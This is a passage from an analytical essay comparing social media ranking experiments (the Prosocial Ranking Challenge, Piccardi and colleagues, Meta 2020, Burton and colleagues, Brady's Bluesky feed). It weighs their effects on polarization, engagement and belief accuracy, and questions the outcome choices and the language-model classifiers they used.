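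The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post announcing its results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says that we can't assume platforms are already Pareto efficient in trading what is good for business against what is good for society. The second Jigsaw-based algorithm supports this best, because it lowered polarization with no reliable change in total time or in users' experiences. Add News lowered polarization by about as much. It looks equally good if only polarization and time count, but worse if users' experiences also count, and someone has to decide whether they do.

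### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

The experiments differed in what they changed, how strongly and for how long.

| | Meta, 2020 | Piccardi and colleagues | Prosocial Ranking Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Order of posts, reshares or like-minded sources | Hostile political posts | Constructive, surprising or news posts, and in one case toxic ones |
| Time under the new ranking | About three months | Seven days | About three to four months by the final survey |
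| Average daily use in the browser | Not limited to the browser | 44 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The target is the most likely explanation. A feed with fewer posts from like-minded sources isn't necessarily friendlier, because their replacements may be insults from the other side. Piccardi and colleagues note that among earlier experiments that showed people more from the other party, one reduced polarization and another increased it. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gauthier and others, who switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization.

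An experiment's length explains little about whether it found an effect, since seven days were enough on X and three months on Facebook were not. The challenge's "six months" also include recruitment and a baseline period. More people answered the survey in the week before the election than the January survey. By the earlier survey, three of the algorithms had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and for at most two weeks on Facebook. Stray and colleagues think they measured lasting effects because users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months, but many of the answers came too early to show that.

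Piccardi's experiment had the strongest treatment because it removed nearly all hostile posts from the feeds of people who used X a lot. The challenge could not change feeds in the phone apps, where most people do most of their scrolling.

The results may not conflict. In the challenge, a single algorithm's effect had to be about 0.035 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is larger than the average effect of all five algorithms. Meta's experiments could also have missed an effect that small.

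### Agreement and accuracy

Designers who want to improve public debate could also aim at what people believe. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) compared ranking rules on a miniature platform. A longer version appeared at the CHI conference in April 2026. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts supporting or opposing six claims. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then rated each claim from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated it again.

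Five rules chose the posts:

- **Random.** Any three posts on the topic.
- **Engagement.** The posts with the most votes, up or down.
- **Personalised engagement.** The posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
- **Bridging.** The posts whose upvotes were most evenly split between liberals and conservatives.
- **Intelligence-based.** Posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

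Burton and colleagues compared simulated groups of 100 people drawn from each condition. On matters of opinion, bridging brought people closer together than personalised engagement did in 65% of comparisons, but it beat random posts in only 35%. On predictions, the intelligence-based rule improved the group's average forecast more than random posts did in 67% of comparisons. It beat plain engagement in only 17%, although readers found the plain engagement feed the least civil and the most emotional.

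The researchers call this partial support for both new rules, under a standard that required each rule to beat only one rival. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) acknowledges that the effects also varied a great deal between topics. Three predictions are too few to show that any rule makes people better forecasters in general.

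Readers gave the feed ranked by personalised engagement the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful, but it did worse on agreement and accuracy than the feeds ranked by every other rule. A platform that took users' ratings as ground truth would have chosen this feed.

A feed can also increase agreement while reducing accuracy. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 20, 60 and 100 percent, a feed persuades them all to say 50 percent, and the event then happens. They now agree, but their average estimate has moved further from the outcome, from 60 to 50 percent.

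| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 20, 60, 100 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Variance (disagreement) | 1,067 | 0 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 2,667 | 2,500 |

The last row is always the sum of the two above it. Here people agree more and are individually a little more accurate, but the group's average forecast is worse. A designer who wants a better-informed public has to decide whether that means better-informed individuals or a better collective judgement.

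### Who decided that polarization should fall?

The challenge follows the 2022 paper's advice to choose an outcome and then look for a ranking that improves it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, a blog post from before the experiment, describes how the organisers chose their outcomes. They consulted scientific advisers, kept the list short because people will answer only so many questions, and let each competing team propose up to three more. Registering the list in advance stopped them from switching outcomes after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that they had picked the right ones. Asking users what they wanted would probably not have led to the same goal, since the stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues simulated left readers slightly colder towards their opponents.

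Less hostility may not always be better. If a party's leaders try to overturn an election, voters may have good reason to feel colder towards it, and a feed that kept their feelings warm would not help them. Stray and colleagues agree that conflict is a normal part of democracy and say they want to make it constructive, not remove it. They cite research linking affective polarization to intolerance, weaker democratic norms and violence, but also scholars who find little evidence for some of these links. In their experiment, polarization fell, but empathy and support for partisan violence did not measurably change. The case for their objective therefore depends either on valuing warmer feelings for their own sake or on benefits that the experiment didn't detect.

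The measure also contains a judgement, because it counts feeling less warm towards one's own party as an improvement. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. If they later rate their own party at 60, the gap shrinks to 40, although they like their opponents no better. In the challenge, about half of the improvement came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the second figure counts only warmth towards the other party.

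Others doubt that feeds are the right place to intervene. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a common misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarization. Their view is compatible with feeds having a small effect, which is all these experiments found.

### Who wrote the definitions?

Language models gave these researchers a new kind of signal. A model can label posts for almost anything people can describe in words, including posts nobody has clicked on yet, at a fraction of the cost of human raters. Because the description is in plain English, outsiders can argue with it more easily than with a weight of 0.708.

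Many of these design choices are debatable. Jigsaw defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, which covers both a partisan rant and a tenant's complaint about a landlord who ignored a gas leak. The instructions for Challenging Stereotypes tell the model to mark a post as conspiratorial if it "promotes/reflects a lack of social trust", which could apply to a sound report on police corruption. The same algorithm rejects posts near either end of a seven-point political scale, so it treats political moderation as a form of quality.

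In Piccardi's experiment, the eight factors came from earlier academic work on threats to democracy, and the researchers set the threshold at four. A post that expresses animosity, distrust, opposition to compromise and a biased view of the facts meets that threshold. A post that supports partisan violence and expresses animosity, but has none of the other six factors, doesn't meet it, even though many people would consider that post worse.

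A good definition can still produce a bad classifier. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. They did not systematically check the model that predicts what average Republicans and Democrats would like, so "diverse approval" here means approval predicted by a language model. Piccardi and colleagues report that their model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. That is a reasonable test of whether the model applies the definition, but it can't show whether the definition is good.

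What a designer does with the label also matters. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that, because of concerns about censorship, the team removed nothing from anyone's feed. Two of the challenge's algorithms, however, replaced posts. Moving a post below the point where most people stop scrolling hides it almost as well as deleting it, but users who want it can still find it.

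William Brady and colleagues tried to avoid judging content by designing a feed that gave less weight to the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies most. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes their test on 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, over eight weeks around the 2024 election. They compared their feed with one ranked by engagement and one in chronological order. Their feed showed less toxic and political content than the engagement feed, and its users said they enjoyed the platform more. People with the engagement feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the other party.

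Representativeness is itself a value, although Brady says that his team only makes feeds more representative and makes no claims about what is good or bad. A feed that reflects the average conversation gives less room to people who post constantly, whether they are campaigning about a neglected injustice or trying to start fights.

### What a few thousand altered feeds can't show

Like Facebook's internal comparisons, these experiments couldn't show how creators would respond to a new ranking, because hardly any of their readers had it. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because it would reach people's phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. All three are plausible, but creators might also adapt by opening the usual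 attack with a compassionate sentence, and a classifier trained on comments from before anyone had a reason to do this might not detect it.

The effect on a platform's business is uncertain for a similar reason. The challenge changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, so some of the extra time on X may have come from people who enjoyed the other two less. If only Facebook adopted the new ranking, its users could leave for sites that hadn't. Burton and colleagues also point out that the comparison groups aren't completely separate, because someone in the control group may see posts shared by friends with an altered feed.

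Members of the challenge's team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds. This would bring the algorithms to phones and keep them running for years. Researchers would learn little about creators, though, unless enough people chose the new feeds to make them worth writing for.
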